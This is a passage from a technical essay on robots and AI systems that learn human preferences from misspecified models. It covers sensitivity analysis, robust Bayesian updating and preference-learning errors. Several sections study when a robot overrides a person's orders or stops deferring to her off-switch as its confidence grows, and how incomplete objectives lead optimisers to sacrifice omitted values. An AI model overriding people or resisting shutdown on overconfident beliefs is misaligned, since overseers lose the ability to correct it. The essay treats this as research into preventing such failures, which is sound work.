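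Randomising doesn't remove this bias. *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014) analyses it in medical trials, where treatment is assigned by chance and is therefore unrelated to the omitted variables. For the closely related probit model, with noise of variance 1, the estimate shrinks by a fraction equal to about half the variance that the omitted variables contribute, as long as that variance is small. A variance of 0.2 shrinks it by about 10%.

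If every weight shrinks by the same factor, the robot still ranks the actions correctly, as it does with a wrong value of β. This is why the robots in Milli and colleagues' simulations could learn the right relative weights for the features they had. But the modelled gap between the actions also shrinks, so a robot that compares this gap with a fixed limit on the omitted part will defer too often.

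When an omitted feature is correlated with an included one, the direction of the error is hard to predict. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) discusses a taste for risk that leads people both to drink and to smoke. Leaving it out of a model of smoking should exaggerate the effect of alcohol, but shrinkage reduces the estimate and can still make it too low. With more than two options, according to *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), an omission also shifts probability among the alternatives in complex ways. A designer who knows that clearance and time rise together therefore can't tell from choice data whether the robot's weight on time is too high or too low.

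### Borrowing from sensitivity analysis

Statisticians have the same difficulty when they estimate a treatment's effect without an experiment, because some unmeasured factor may explain the result. They use *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong that factor would have to be to explain it.

Cinelli and Hazlett illustrate their method with a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored 0.097 higher on a 0-to-1 scale of favourable attitudes to peace. Perhaps people who lived in the village centre were both more likely to be hurt and more inclined to peace. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live there, living in the centre would have to raise the peace score by about 0.4 to explain the whole effect. This seems hard to believe, given how alike the centres and outskirts of these small villages are.

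For factors that nobody can name, Cinelli and Hazlett measure strength by the share of the remaining variation that a factor explains, which doesn't depend on units. Their *robustness value* is the share it would have to explain of both the treatment and the outcome to remove the estimated effect:

RV = ½(√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

Here f is the estimate's t-value divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. In the Darfur study, f is 0.149 and the robustness value is 13.9%. An omitted factor that explains less than 13.9% of the remaining variation in either attitudes or who was hurt can still overturn the result if it explains enough of the other. If it explained all the remaining variation in attitudes, it would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variation in who was hurt.

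More data of the same kind won't make a conclusion robust in this sense. With a t-value of 200, the treatment explains nearly all the remaining variation in a sample of about a hundred, but less than 0.5% in a sample of ten million. Likewise, a robot that has watched its owner for years may estimate the weight on time very precisely and still have a break-even weight for clearance no higher than before.

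The statistician Paul Rosenbaum asks how much hidden bias would make it plausible that a treatment has no effect. *Beyond Standard Errors, Part I* explains his measure, Γ, by comparing two people who look alike on everything the researcher recorded. The odds that one of them received the treatment can be up to Γ times the odds for the other, so Γ = 1 means there is no hidden bias.

The same idea applies to orders, although Rosenbaum did not apply it to them. For a noisily rational person, an omitted part worth x multiplies the odds of an order by exp(x/β). In the cup example, x has to reach 1 to reverse the decision, so the break-even Γ is 1.65 at β = 2 and about 55 at β = 0.25. An omission that large would be obvious in the orders of a careful person, whose β is low, but could easily go unnoticed if the person is erratic and β is high.

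### What could set the limit?

That application suggests one way to calibrate the limit without observing the feature, by comparing the person's orders in situations that look identical to the robot. At β = 2, she orders the detour 38% of the time when the room is empty and 62% of the time when she is sitting beside the direct path. The odds differ by a factor of 2.7, well above 1.65. About 60 orders in each situation would usually be enough to detect the difference. The comparison requires that β is roughly right and that the test includes a room where the omitted feature varies.

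The variation that the model leaves unexplained gives a looser limit. *Long Story Short* (2021), which extends the theory of omitted-variable bias beyond linear models, shows that the bias is the product of a scale we can estimate from the data and a factor we can't. The more of the outcome the observed variables explain, the less bias is possible. Time explains only 43% of the variation in her scores for the three paths, so the bias could be large. But this percentage is an average, and a high one could hide a rare danger. If she almost never sat near the robot's path, time could explain 99% of the variation in her scores, and relying on it could still be dangerous when she did.

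The most common method is to compare the omitted factor with known ones. In Darfur, attackers singled out women, so Cinelli and Hazlett argue that gender was probably the strongest influence on who was hurt. An omitted factor as strong as gender would leave 77% of the estimated effect, and one three times as strong would leave 32%.

A common informal way of comparing an omitted variable with an observed one can understate how much the omission matters. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and two equally strong confounding variables, one of them omitted. The estimated effect was 0.5. The informal method, which relies on the observed variable's apparent strength, implied that accounting for a similar hidden variable would lower the estimate only to 0.31, when the correct answer was 0. The method fails because the omission also distorts the observed variable's apparent strength.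 *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can mislead when the included variables are correlated with the omitted one, as time is with clearance.

A robot's natural way to judge how large an omitted feature would have to be is to compare the gap with the largest contribution that any one modelled feature makes to it. When time is the only modelled feature, an omitted feature that matters slightly more than time is enough to reverse the decision. If three features each favoured the robot's choice by 1, a single omitted feature would have to matter more than three times as much as any of them. An override is therefore safer when several modelled features support it than when the whole gap comes from one.

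But the features in a model are a doubtful guide to those outside it. *How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (2026) repeats the caution that there is no inherent reason for bias from observed variables to indicate the bias from unobserved ones. According to *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025), such comparisons also depend on which variables happened to be observed, and the data alone can't refute even the claim that the bias is zero. Designers probably include the features they think matter most, which favours the comparison, but they also leave out whatever is hard to measure. In the recommender system that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe, advertising revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, regardless of how much people value each.

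*Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, notes that people who use robustness measures usually have to judge directly how large a bias is plausible. For this reason, Cinelli and Hazlett decline to name a universal threshold. A robustness value of 15% may be reassuring in a study where the researchers know how people came to receive the treatment, but worthless in one where they don't. They also warn that a weak benchmark makes a result look stronger than it is. Anyone who wants to show that a robot may safely act alone will be tempted to use one.

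### Worst case or regret?

A designer can act on an agreed limit in more than one way. Suppose the designer believes that w lies between 0 and 1.5 but has no probabilities within that range. One option is to maximise the worst-case value by choosing the action whose lowest possible reward is highest. Another is *minimax regret*, which means choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines regret as the reward of the best available action minus the reward of the action chosen.

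*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to uncertain rewards. Because people find it hard to specify a reward function precisely, the method computes robust plans from partial information and is meant to elicit no more precision than a near-optimal plan needs. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) considers planning when the costs and effects of actions are uncertain, and describes minimax regret as a way to find robust plans that aren't overly conservative.

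In the cup example, the worst-case rule has an odd defect. Its answer depends on whether the designer describes the omitted feature as clearance, which is good, or as closeness, which is bad:

| | Direct path | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value, with clearance as a benefit | −1 | −2 | Direct path |
| Worst-case value, with closeness as a harm | −4 | −2 | Detour |
| Largest regret, either way | 2 | 1 | Detour |

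The two descriptions differ by 2w on both paths, so they express the same preferences. Regret depends only on the difference between the paths, so the 2w cancels.

The override threshold also uses differences, but it applies the worst case to the gain from overriding, so the robot defers as soon as w might exceed 0.5. Minimax regret also counts what the person loses if the robot follows a mistaken order, so the robot defers only when w might exceed 1. With two actions, minimax regret means overriding whenever the midpoint of the possible true gaps is positive. Here the gap ranges from 1 − 2w, evaluated at the largest plausible w, to 1.

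Minimax regret can therefore make the robot override too readily. If clearance might count for or against the detour by equal amounts, the midpoint stays at 1 however wide the range is, so the robot always overrides. The order itself is a reason to reject that symmetry, because a person who asks for the detour is more likely to have a reason for it than against it.

Minimizing the largest regret can also make the robot too timid, because it ignores probabilities. Suppose an override is worth 5 in the model, with a 5% chance of causing an omitted harm of 12. The largest regret is 7 for overriding and 5 for obeying, so the robot obeys, even though overriding would gain 4.4 on average. The robot would also obey under the override threshold, which rises as the limit on w loosens. If w could be as high as 10, the robot would need a modelled gap above 20 to overrule an order for the detour, and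 would almost never correct a slip.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in the worst case, a robot with an incomplete objective destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in one it is pursuing. A person who wants the best guaranteed outcome must then switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of exactly 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsatisfying and then assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices an omitted attribute only when this serves its objective.

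### Why stronger optimisation raises the stakes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem does not assume that the robot is wasteful. When resources are limited, any robot that maximizes its objective trades away the attributes the objective omits, and if it settles at a final state, all of those attributes end at their minimum levels. That alone need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be quite tolerable.

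The theorem gives a condition under which an incomplete objective leads to disaster. Suppose that for every level of value u, however low, the set of feasible states worth at least u to the person is bounded. Then, for any such u, any incomplete objective eventually leaves her at or below u, provided that the minimum of some omitted attribute is low enough. In the proof, because the set is bounded, it contains a state where the robot's objective is highest within the set. From there the robot can raise its objective further by trading away a little more of an omitted attribute. The best state by the robot's objective must therefore lie outside the set, where the person gets less than u.

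The converse also holds. If the set is unbounded for some u, there is an incomplete objective that the robot can pursue to the limit while repeatedly returning the person to at least u. Suppose she values two attributes equally, and they trade off one for one. An efficient robot that raises the first at the expense of the second never makes her worse off, however far it goes. This is no longer guaranteed when returns diminish. Roughly, the theorem applies when each further unit of an attribute adds less value per unit of resources, with that value approaching zero.

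In the recommender example, the total value is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with advertising revenue and engagement quality at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total of 16. If it shifts resources evenly towards the first two, the total rises to 20 when all four stand at 5, and someone who checked the system at that point would find it working well. The total then falls to 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach 0.

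The cup has the same structure if the robot can choose any path between the direct one and the detour. Suppose a path with clearance c takes 1 + c²/4 units of time, which matches both of the original paths. The ordered detour is then the best path for her, and a robot that models only time would like to pass closer:

| Clearance | Modelled gain over the order | True change | Break-even w |
|---|---|---|---|
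| 1.5 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | −0.56 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

Giving up the last half unit of clearance makes the outcome only 0.06 better in the robot's model but 0.44 worse for her. As the robot optimises harder, the modelled gap grows but the break-even weight on clearance falls, so a weaker preference for clearance is enough to make the override a mistake. A large modelled gap is therefore poor evidence that an override is safe if the robot chose that override by searching for the largest gap.

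Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two solutions. In the first, the robot holds every omitted attribute at its current level. The omitted part of the gap is then zero, so any gain in the robot's objective is a real gain, provided that the objective values the remaining attributes correctly. It is hard to guarantee that the robot will hold a large set of attributes fixed when nobody has listed them. In the second, the person keeps revising the objective. If the robot is efficient, each small step helps her as long as the objective contains the attributes that currently bring her the most value for the resources they use. In the recommender, these are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when she should stop the system. She can revise the objective or stop the system only if the robot leaves her able to intervene and changes the world slowly enough for her to react.

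## Inference that stays uncertain when every hypothesis is wrong

A person who revises a robot's objective in small steps relies on the robot to keep accepting her revisions. A robot with a misspecified model tends to accept fewer of them over time, because it grows more confident as it receives more orders, even if all its hypotheses are false. Statisticians have known about this effect since the 1960s and have developed several ways of updating beliefs that preserve more uncertainty.

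### Growing sure of the least bad hypothesis

After n orders, Bayes' rule gives roughly

P(θ | n orders) ∝ P(θ) × exp(−n × KL(θ))

where KL(θ) is the KL divergence between how the person actually chooses and how she would choose if θ were true. If no hypothesis is true, every divergence is above zero and every term shrinks. The term with the smallest divergence shrinks most slowly, so when the robot divides by the total, that hypothesis ends up with nearly all the probability.

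Robert Berk described this behaviour in 1966, and Halbert White analysed the counterpart for maximum likelihood in 1982. In *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved a version that also covers models with infinitely many parameters, provided the prior gives enough probability to hypotheses near the one closest to the truth and the model is not too complex. Beliefs then converge about as fast as the model allows, much as they would if it were correct, so fast convergence is not evidence that a model is right.

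The noisily rational formula with a linear reward is an easy case, because the logarithm of each choice probability is a concave function of the weights. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) shows that with this kind of concavity and a unique closest hypothesis, the posterior approaches a normal distribution even when the model is wrong, and its standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In other models the convergence can fail, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which the usual assumptions are not enough.

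### How confidence ends deference

In the off-switch game with Gaussian beliefs, the robot should wait for the person's decision only if |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β). As it collects orders, μ settles and σ² keeps falling. Suppose μ = 1, β = 1 and σ² = 20/n. The robot stops waiting after ten orders. If its model omits a feature that contributes a variance of 3.75 to U, as in the earlier example, the correct σ² is 20/n + 3.75. This never falls below the break-even value of 2, so the robot should always wait. (Alignment researchers call the extreme case, in which a robot has learned all it can and no longer gains from deferring, the problem of fully updated deference.)

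A case with two hypotheses makes it easier to compare remedies. Under the first, the robot's plan is worth 1 to the person, and under the second it is worth −1. Neither hypothesis includes the cup's clearance from her body, so both are false, and the plan is really worth −1 because it brings the cup too close. Let p be the probability the robot gives to the first hypothesis, and q the probability that she judges a plan of this size correctly. Waiting is worth pq − (1 − p)(1 − q), or p + q − 1, and acting is worth 2p − 1. The deference incentive is therefore

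D = q − p

If both possible mistakes are equally bad, the robot should let her decide as long as its confidence in its own choice is lower than her chance of being right. At β = 0.5 she is right 88% of the time, so the robot should stop deferring when its odds in favour of the first hypothesis pass 7.4 to 1.

Suppose the odds start even, and the first hypothesis fits her orders better by 0.05 in log-likelihood per order. Ignoring chance variation, the odds after n orders are exp(0.05n). They pass 7.4 to 1 after 40 orders and reach about 148 to 1 after 100. By then D is −0.11 and the robot acts, so she loses 1. If it had waited, she would have stopped it 88% of the time and lost 0.12 on average.

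### Giving the data less weight

The simplest remedy raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

P(θ | choices) ∝ P(θ) × P(choices | θ)^η

Statisticians call the result a *tempered* or *power posterior*. With η = 1 it is the ordinary posterior, and with η = 0 the robot keeps its prior and learns nothing. With η = 0.1, ten orders count as one. In the example, 100 orders then give odds of exp(0.5), or 1.6 to 1, and the robot waits. But the odds still grow without limit. They pass 7.4 to 1 after 400 orders and reach 148 to 1 after 1,000, so a fixed power postpones the overconfidence by a factor of ten and does nothing else. (A robot that infers the noise level together with the weights can get a similar effect, because a higher β makes each order weaker evidence.)

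Peter Grünwald proposed a method called SafeBayes that learns the power from the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, set it out as follows. Choose a list of candidate powers, starting at 1 and going down. For each power, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, then calculate the average loss from predicting the next observation with a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior:

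loss at step i = E[−log P(xᵢ | θ)], with θ drawn from the tempered posterior

The robot adds up the losses and picks the power with the smallest total. Scoring the posterior's averaged prediction instead, with −log E[P(xᵢ | θ)], tends to select a power close to 1, because an average of many bad hypotheses can predict better than the best single one. When it does, this score rewards the robot for spreading its belief over bad hypotheses.

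Grünwald and van Ommen tested this on a regression problem where ordinary Bayesian inference goes wrong. Half the data points lay exactly at (0, 0), and the other half had random x-values with y-values scattered around zero. The models wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but they included the best prediction, a flat line at zero. As data accumulated, the ordinary posterior moved away from the flat line to more and more complicated curves. In one run with 100 points and polynomials up to degree 50, SafeBayes selected a power of about 0.4 and predicted well.

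SafeBayes does not solve the robot's problem, because it is designed to find the closest hypothesis, and here the closest hypothesis leads to the wrong decision. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that SafeBayes selects a power far below 1 only if the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate, and in the two-hypothesis example it concentrates quickly. Each time the robot draws the hypothesis further from the truth, it loses an extra 0.05 on average, so the faster it settles on the closer one, the smaller its total loss. Among powers up to 1, a power of 1 therefore does best on average, and the robot reaches odds of 148 to 1 as before.

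Another way to set the power is to check how well the model predicts. Li and Luo (2026) do this in *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors*, where the task is to find the best input to a function that takes a lot of time or resources to evaluate. Their procedure lowers the power when prediction errors are larger than the model's uncertainty implies, and moves it back towards 1 as predictions improve. A robot could adjust the power in the same way, based on how well it predicts a person's orders. This would not have caught the mistake with the busy person, though, because the wrong weight on clearance predicted exactly how often she ordered the detour.

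### Coarsening: a limit on what the data can prove

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, start from the event on which Bayes' rule conditions. The ordinary rule assumes that the model produced exactly the data observed. If the model is only approximately right, that assumption is false. They suppose instead that the model produced some ideal data that nobody saw, and that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version. The robot then conditions only on the ideal data being close to what it observed:

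P(θ | divergence between observed and ideal data < R)

The designer rarely knows how much corruption to expect, so he gives R an exponential distribution with mean 1/α. When the data are a person's orders, the ideal data are the choices she would make if she followed the noisily rational formula, and the corruption is how far her habits move her orders from those choices.

This *coarsened posterior* sounds hard to compute, but Miller and Dunson show that it is approximately a tempered posterior whose power falls as data accumulate:

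η = 1/(1 + n/α)

The formula comes from adding two kinds of variation. With n observations, chance makes the data vary by an amount of order 1/n, and corruption adds variation of order 1/α. The n observations therefore carry as much information as 1/(1/n + 1/α) clean ones. This number is close to n when n is much smaller than α, and it never exceeds α.

At α = 20, 100 orders count as 16.7 and a million count as just under 20. The odds in the example are therefore exp(0.05 × 16.7), or 2.3 to 1, after 100 orders, and they never exceed exp(0.05 × 20), or 2.7 to 1.

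| Update | Odds after 100 orders | Odds after 1,000 orders | Robot stops deferring after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posterior | 148 to 1 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 | 40 orders |
| Fixed power of 0.1 | 1.6 to 1 | 148 to 1 | 400 orders |
| Coarsened, α = 20 | 2.3 to 1 | 2.67 to 1 | never |

With α = 100, the odds can rise to 148 to 1, and the robot stops deferring after 67 orders. In this example, the robot keeps deferring permanently only if α is below 40.

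Using the example of a coin that may or may not be fair, Miller and Dunson suggest setting α to about 1/(2ε²) if corruption might shift the proportion of heads by about ε. They allow for a shift of 0.02, which gives α = 1,250, and then simulate a fair coin whose results are recorded as heads 51% of the time. The hypothesis that the coin is fair eventually becomes improbable under the ordinary posterior but remains more probable than not under the coarsened one. When the recorded rate is 56%, a shift well beyond the 0.02 allowed, the hypothesis becomes improbable under both.

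By this rule, α = 20 allows for a shift of about 16 percentage points in a choice that should be even. That is not unrealistically large for human behaviour, since the busy person's divergence of 0.061 corresponds to an α of about 16.

Miller and Dunson acknowledge that a coarsened posterior may be less concentrated than it should be if the model turns out better than expected. If the plan in the example were really worth 1, a permanently uncertain robot would keep asking a person who blocks 12% of good plans, and would lose 0.12 on average each time.

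Divergence is also an average, so it can hide a rare danger, just as the share of variation a model explains can. If an omitted feature affects her orders in only one situation in a hundred, a designer who chose α by the overall fit would set it too high.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Tempering and coarsening still need a formula for how the person chooses. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace it with a loss function l(θ, x), which measures how badly θ accounts for an observation x:

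P(θ | x) ∝ P(θ) × exp(−w l(θ, x))

If the loss is −log P(x | θ) and w = 1, this is Bayes' rule. Bissiri and colleagues derive the exponential form by requiring coherence, meaning that updating on two observations together gives the same result as updating on them one after the other. The approximate coarsened posterior does not have this property, because each new order changes the power applied to all the earlier ones. A robot that uses it has to keep the total log-likelihood of past orders and recompute its beliefs from the prior.

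A designer can choose a loss that limits the damage from a single mistaken order. Suppose a careful person, with β = 0.25, orders an option that is worse than the alternative by 2 under one hypothesis and better by 2 under another. The ordinary update changes the odds between the hypotheses by a factor of nearly 3,000. With a loss that is 1 when θ ranks the ordered option below the alternative and 0 otherwise, the odds change by a factor of 2.7 at w = 1.

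With a general loss, nothing fixes the weight w. Bissiri and colleagues offer several ways to set it without recommending one. For example, the designer can judge how many observations the prior is worth, or adjust w until the posterior's intervals match the confidence intervals from a method without a prior. They also allow for information that has no probability model, such as an expert's remark that θ is close to zero, by giving it a loss such as wθ². A robot could handle a remark like "I'm not in a hurry" the same way, if its model contains a weight that the remark applies to.

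When the model is wrong, the prior and posterior in Bissiri and colleagues' framework describe beliefs about which θ minimises the expected loss. With the logarithmic loss, this is the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. A robot that assigns 99% probability to a hypothesis is therefore 99% sure that this hypothesis fits best among those it considers, even if it fits badly.

### Averaging over resampled data

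*Bagging* changes the data and leaves Bayes' rule alone. Huggins and Miller (2019), in *Robust Inference and Model Criticism Using Bagged Posteriors*, draw many artificial datasets from the real one, picking observations at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. They compute an ordinary posterior for each dataset and average the results:

P_bagged(θ | x) ≈ (1/B) × Σ P(θ | x*_b), for b = 1, …, B

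Here x*_b is the b-th resampled dataset, and B is typically between 50 and 100. The variance of the result is the average variance of the separate posteriors plus the variance of their means. The second term measures how much the robot's conclusions would have changed with slightly different data. It comes from the data's real variability, whatever the model assumes.

Suppose the person rates one path many times. The robot assumes that her ratings have a variance of 1, but the real variance is 4, because the ratings depend on where she is sitting and the model omits this. After 100 ratings, the ordinary posterior for the average rating has a standard deviation of 0.1, though the real uncertainty is 0.2. The bagged posterior has a standard deviation of 0.22, which is slightly too cautious. Huggins and Miller recommend this much caution as a default, and show how to choose the size of the resampled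 datasets to match the real uncertainty more closely. They also use the gap between the ordinary and bagged variances to measure how badly the model fits.

Bagging helps most when two false hypotheses fit the data about equally well. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (2020) shows that ordinary model probabilities are highly unstable in this case. Suppose the difference in log-likelihood between two hypotheses averages zero per order, with a standard deviation of 0.5. After 400 orders, the ordinary posterior assigns more than 99% probability to one of the hypotheses in about 65% of possible histories, and which one it favors is a matter of chance. The bagged posterior reaches that level in only about 2% of histories.

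When one hypothesis fits better, bagging only makes the robot slower to become confident in it. With the same standard deviation and an average difference of 0.05, the bagged probability in a typical history is about 83% after 100 orders, so the robot still waits, but the probability passes 88% after about 150. In the ratings example, all the standard deviations also shrink as ratings accumulate, because they describe doubt about the average rating. Neither posterior accounts for the possibility that her rating today is far below the average, as it could be if she is sitting next to the path.

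### Brittle conclusions

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) prove in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* that a small error in the model can cause a large problem immediately. When observations are continuous, two people can use models that are arbitrarily close by standard measures of distance, see the same data, and reach opposite conclusions. Someone who wants a particular conclusion can always reach it by slightly changing the prior and model. The remedies so far treat a small error as a small problem that builds up.

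Under a continuous model, any observation measured finely enough has almost no probability. A tiny change to the model exactly where the data fell can therefore make one hypothesis fit the data far better than any other. The person in Hong and colleagues' example exploited the same weakness with a quirk that affected a tiny interval around the number she picked.

Bayesian inference is robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite. Owhadi and colleagues illustrate this with a bag of 102 coins, 101 of them fair and one that always lands heads. If someone picks a coin and gets ten heads in a row, the probability that it is the unfair coin is about 0.91. Miscounting the bag as 100 coins, or assuming that slightly unbalanced coins are fair, barely changes that probability. Inference is similarly robust for a robot that hears one of three possible orders, but it may not be for one that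 measures the exact force and direction of a push on its arm.

The practical importance of this is unclear, because the theorems concern the worst possible change to a model, and nothing suggests that real errors fall exactly where the data do. *Brittleness of Bayesian inference and new Selberg formulas* (2013) adds that the problem does not seem to come mainly from the Bayesian method, so switching to another kind of inference would not remove it. Owhadi and colleagues suggest that learning and robustness conflict. The coarsened posterior fits this suggestion because it is stable under small changes to the data distribution and, for the same reason, never becomes certain.

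They also warn about rare events. A normal distribution fitted to data will match the mean and standard deviation, but it can understate the probability of a result six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of about 14 million. Similarly, an AI may learn a person's average preferences well from everyday orders but learn almost nothing from them about a rare disaster.

### Pairwise comparisons and language models

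Language models are the largest systems that learn from human choices. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the standard *Bradley–Terry* model explains their choices by giving each response a score. This model is the noisily rational formula with two options and β = 1.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that training finds the scores whose predicted choices are closest to the real ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If some scores reproduce the real preferences exactly, training recovers those preferences for the pairs that people compare. Otherwise, the result is a compromise that depends on which pairs people compare.

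That dependence can reverse a preference. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO can represent only rewards that correspond to some setting of the language model's parameters. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model has a single parameter, which raises the first response's reward by exactly as much as it lowers the second's. If people mostly compare the first response with the third, training raises the first response's reward to fit those comparisons. This lowers the reward of the second response, the best of the three, and the trained model prefers the first. The reversal happens once people compare the first and third about 3.6 times as often as each of the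 other pairs. It persists even with unlimited data from people who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

Gopalan and colleagues' AuxDPO adds auxiliary variables so that training can represent rewards outside the original set. It matched people's preferences on unseen comparisons better than DPO did. Unlike tempering or bagging, it enlarges the model.

When the model omits a feature that affects people's preferences, these scores can rank options wrongly. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues for preferences that depend on a context the learner doesn't observe. If people compare all pairs equally often, training ranks the options by how often they win, which may not match their average value. Suppose that in 80% of situations the direct path is better for the person by 1,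 and in the other 20%, when she sits beside it, it is worse by 10. If she chooses carefully, the direct path wins about 80% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although always taking it would leave her worse off by 1.2 on average. More comparisons only make the robot surer of this ranking. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a related case with four responses, in which the comparisons favour one group of responses and the fitted scores favour the other.

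Some recent methods make training more robust. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that more data is unlikely to resolve the uncertainty in human preferences, and it trains against the worst-case preferences within a fixed distance of the recorded ones. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) replaces the KL divergence with one less sensitive to contaminated data. Comparisons with flipped labels then lose their influence, and the method can identify them.

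Discarding flipped labels makes sense if the errors are in the data, but it can make matters worse if the error is in the model. If a robot models only time, an order to take the detour looks like a flipped label, and a method that gives such orders less weight will throw away the only evidence of what the model omits.

### Doubt about something the model does not contain

Tempered, coarsened and bagged posteriors all redistribute probability among the hypotheses the designer wrote down. None of them adds a hypothesis that includes the omitted feature.

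Suppose the robot's model contains only time, and the designer allows two weights, −0.5 and −1.5, with equal probability. The direct path is really worth 1 less than the detour, but it saves one unit of time, so the robot's model values it at 0.5 or 1.5 more. Changing the power cannot help, because the direct path is better under both hypotheses. Even a power of zero, which makes the robot ignore every order and return to its prior, leaves no probability that the direct path is worse. With β = 0.5, acting is worth 1 in the robot's model and waiting is worth 0.90, so the robot acts.

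The robot does better if its prior also allows positive weights on time. Tempering can then preserve some probability that she likes slow paths, which gives the robot a reason to wait. That reason is mistaken, but waiting still gives her the chance to stop the robot. This kind of deference depends on luck, because some hypothesis in the model has to count the plan as harmful, even if for the wrong reason.

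Even then, the robot may not know what to do after she stops it. When it can also take the wide loop, no weight on time makes the detour the best of the three paths. If she vetoes the direct path, the robot may conclude that she likes slow paths and propose the loop, which is worse for her than the direct path.

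## Detecting that no hypothesis explains the person

If a robot's model of a person's preferences includes only time, the robot cannot infer that she minds how close the cup comes to her, however cautiously it spreads its beliefs across its hypotheses. To detect that something is missing, it has to check whether any of those hypotheses explains her orders well. Bayes' rule discards information about how well the hypotheses fit overall, so a detector has to recover it from the orders themselves.

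### Could any weights have produced this order?

Milli and colleagues built a test on their result about first orders. The robot obeys every order for an initial period of B rounds, the *burn-in*. For each of these orders it estimates the weights from that order alone, as if it had seen no others, and checks whether it would have chosen the ordered action under that estimate. The test statistic is the share of orders that pass:

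Õ₁ = (number of burn-in orders that the one-order estimate reproduces) / B

If Õ₁ is below 1 − ε, for some small ε, the robot keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts acting on the weights it estimates from all the orders.

A maximum-likelihood robot obeys a first order whenever some weights make the ordered action the best one. An order that fails the check is *dominated*, meaning that no weights in the model could justify it. If the model has the right features, only a mistaken order can be dominated, so a low Õ₁ suggests that features are missing. (The paper says Õ₁ should be close to one if "undominated orders are expected to be rare", but the argument requires dominated orders to be rare.) The check doesn't work for the posterior-mean robot, which may refuse a first order just because of its prior.

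In their simulations, Milli and colleagues used the first ten orders as the burn-in. Robots with missing features achieved a higher autonomy advantage A with the test than without it, and robots with no missing features did equally well either way. The burn-in does not reduce performance in the long run, because it ends after a fixed number of rounds.

The test detects that the robot's model is wrong when the robot models only time and can choose between the direct path, the detour and the wide loop. Whatever weight the robot puts on time, the detour is never best, but at β = 2 the person orders it 51% of the time. The chance that the person gives ten orders in a row without choosing the detour is less than one in a thousand. So the robot almost certainly stays obedient, and A is 0 instead of −0.32.

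Ten orders are too few to reliably detect a model that is only moderately incomplete. In the simulated game, a robot with two of the ten true features can reproduce only about 55% of orders, so it is almost sure to fail. A robot with four can reproduce about 95%, so it passes all ten checks at least about 60% of the time. After passing, it does worse than an obedient robot by about 0.4 per round, by the calculation used earlier for the long-run values of A. A burn-in of 100 orders would nearly always detect the four-feature robot.

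### How random would she have to be?

The burn-in test gives each order a pass or a fail. Bobu and colleagues instead measure how badly each hypothesis fits, by letting the robot infer the noise level β together with the weights. (Their paper uses β for the inverse.) The noisily rational formula, applied to whole paths, gives the probability P(x | θ, β) that she demonstrates path x. The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β) and updates it after each demonstration:

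b′(θ, β) ∝ P(x | θ, β) × b(θ, β)

Since behaviour depends only on θ/β, the robot considers only weight vectors of length 1. Without that restriction it could trade larger weights for more noise, and β would mean nothing. The robot raises a flag if every hypothesis needs a high noise level:

for every θ, the most probable β given θ is above a threshold

Suppose a careful person orders the detour ten times out of ten, and the robot again models only time. With one feature and a weight vector of length 1, the robot has only two hypotheses, a weight of −1 and a weight of +1. The last row of the table shows the hypothesis the model lacks.

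| Hypothesis | Best-fitting β | Probability of each detour order |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes spending time | 4.3 | 35% |
| She likes spending time | As high as allowed | 33% |
| She dislikes spending time and likes clearance | As low as allowed | Nearly 100% |

Both of the robot's hypotheses fit her choices best when the robot assumes she picks among three paths almost at random. With a threshold of 3, for example, the robot would flag that neither hypothesis explains her. If its model included clearance, the robot would infer the lowest noise level the designer allowed.

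### Demonstrations and pushes from real people

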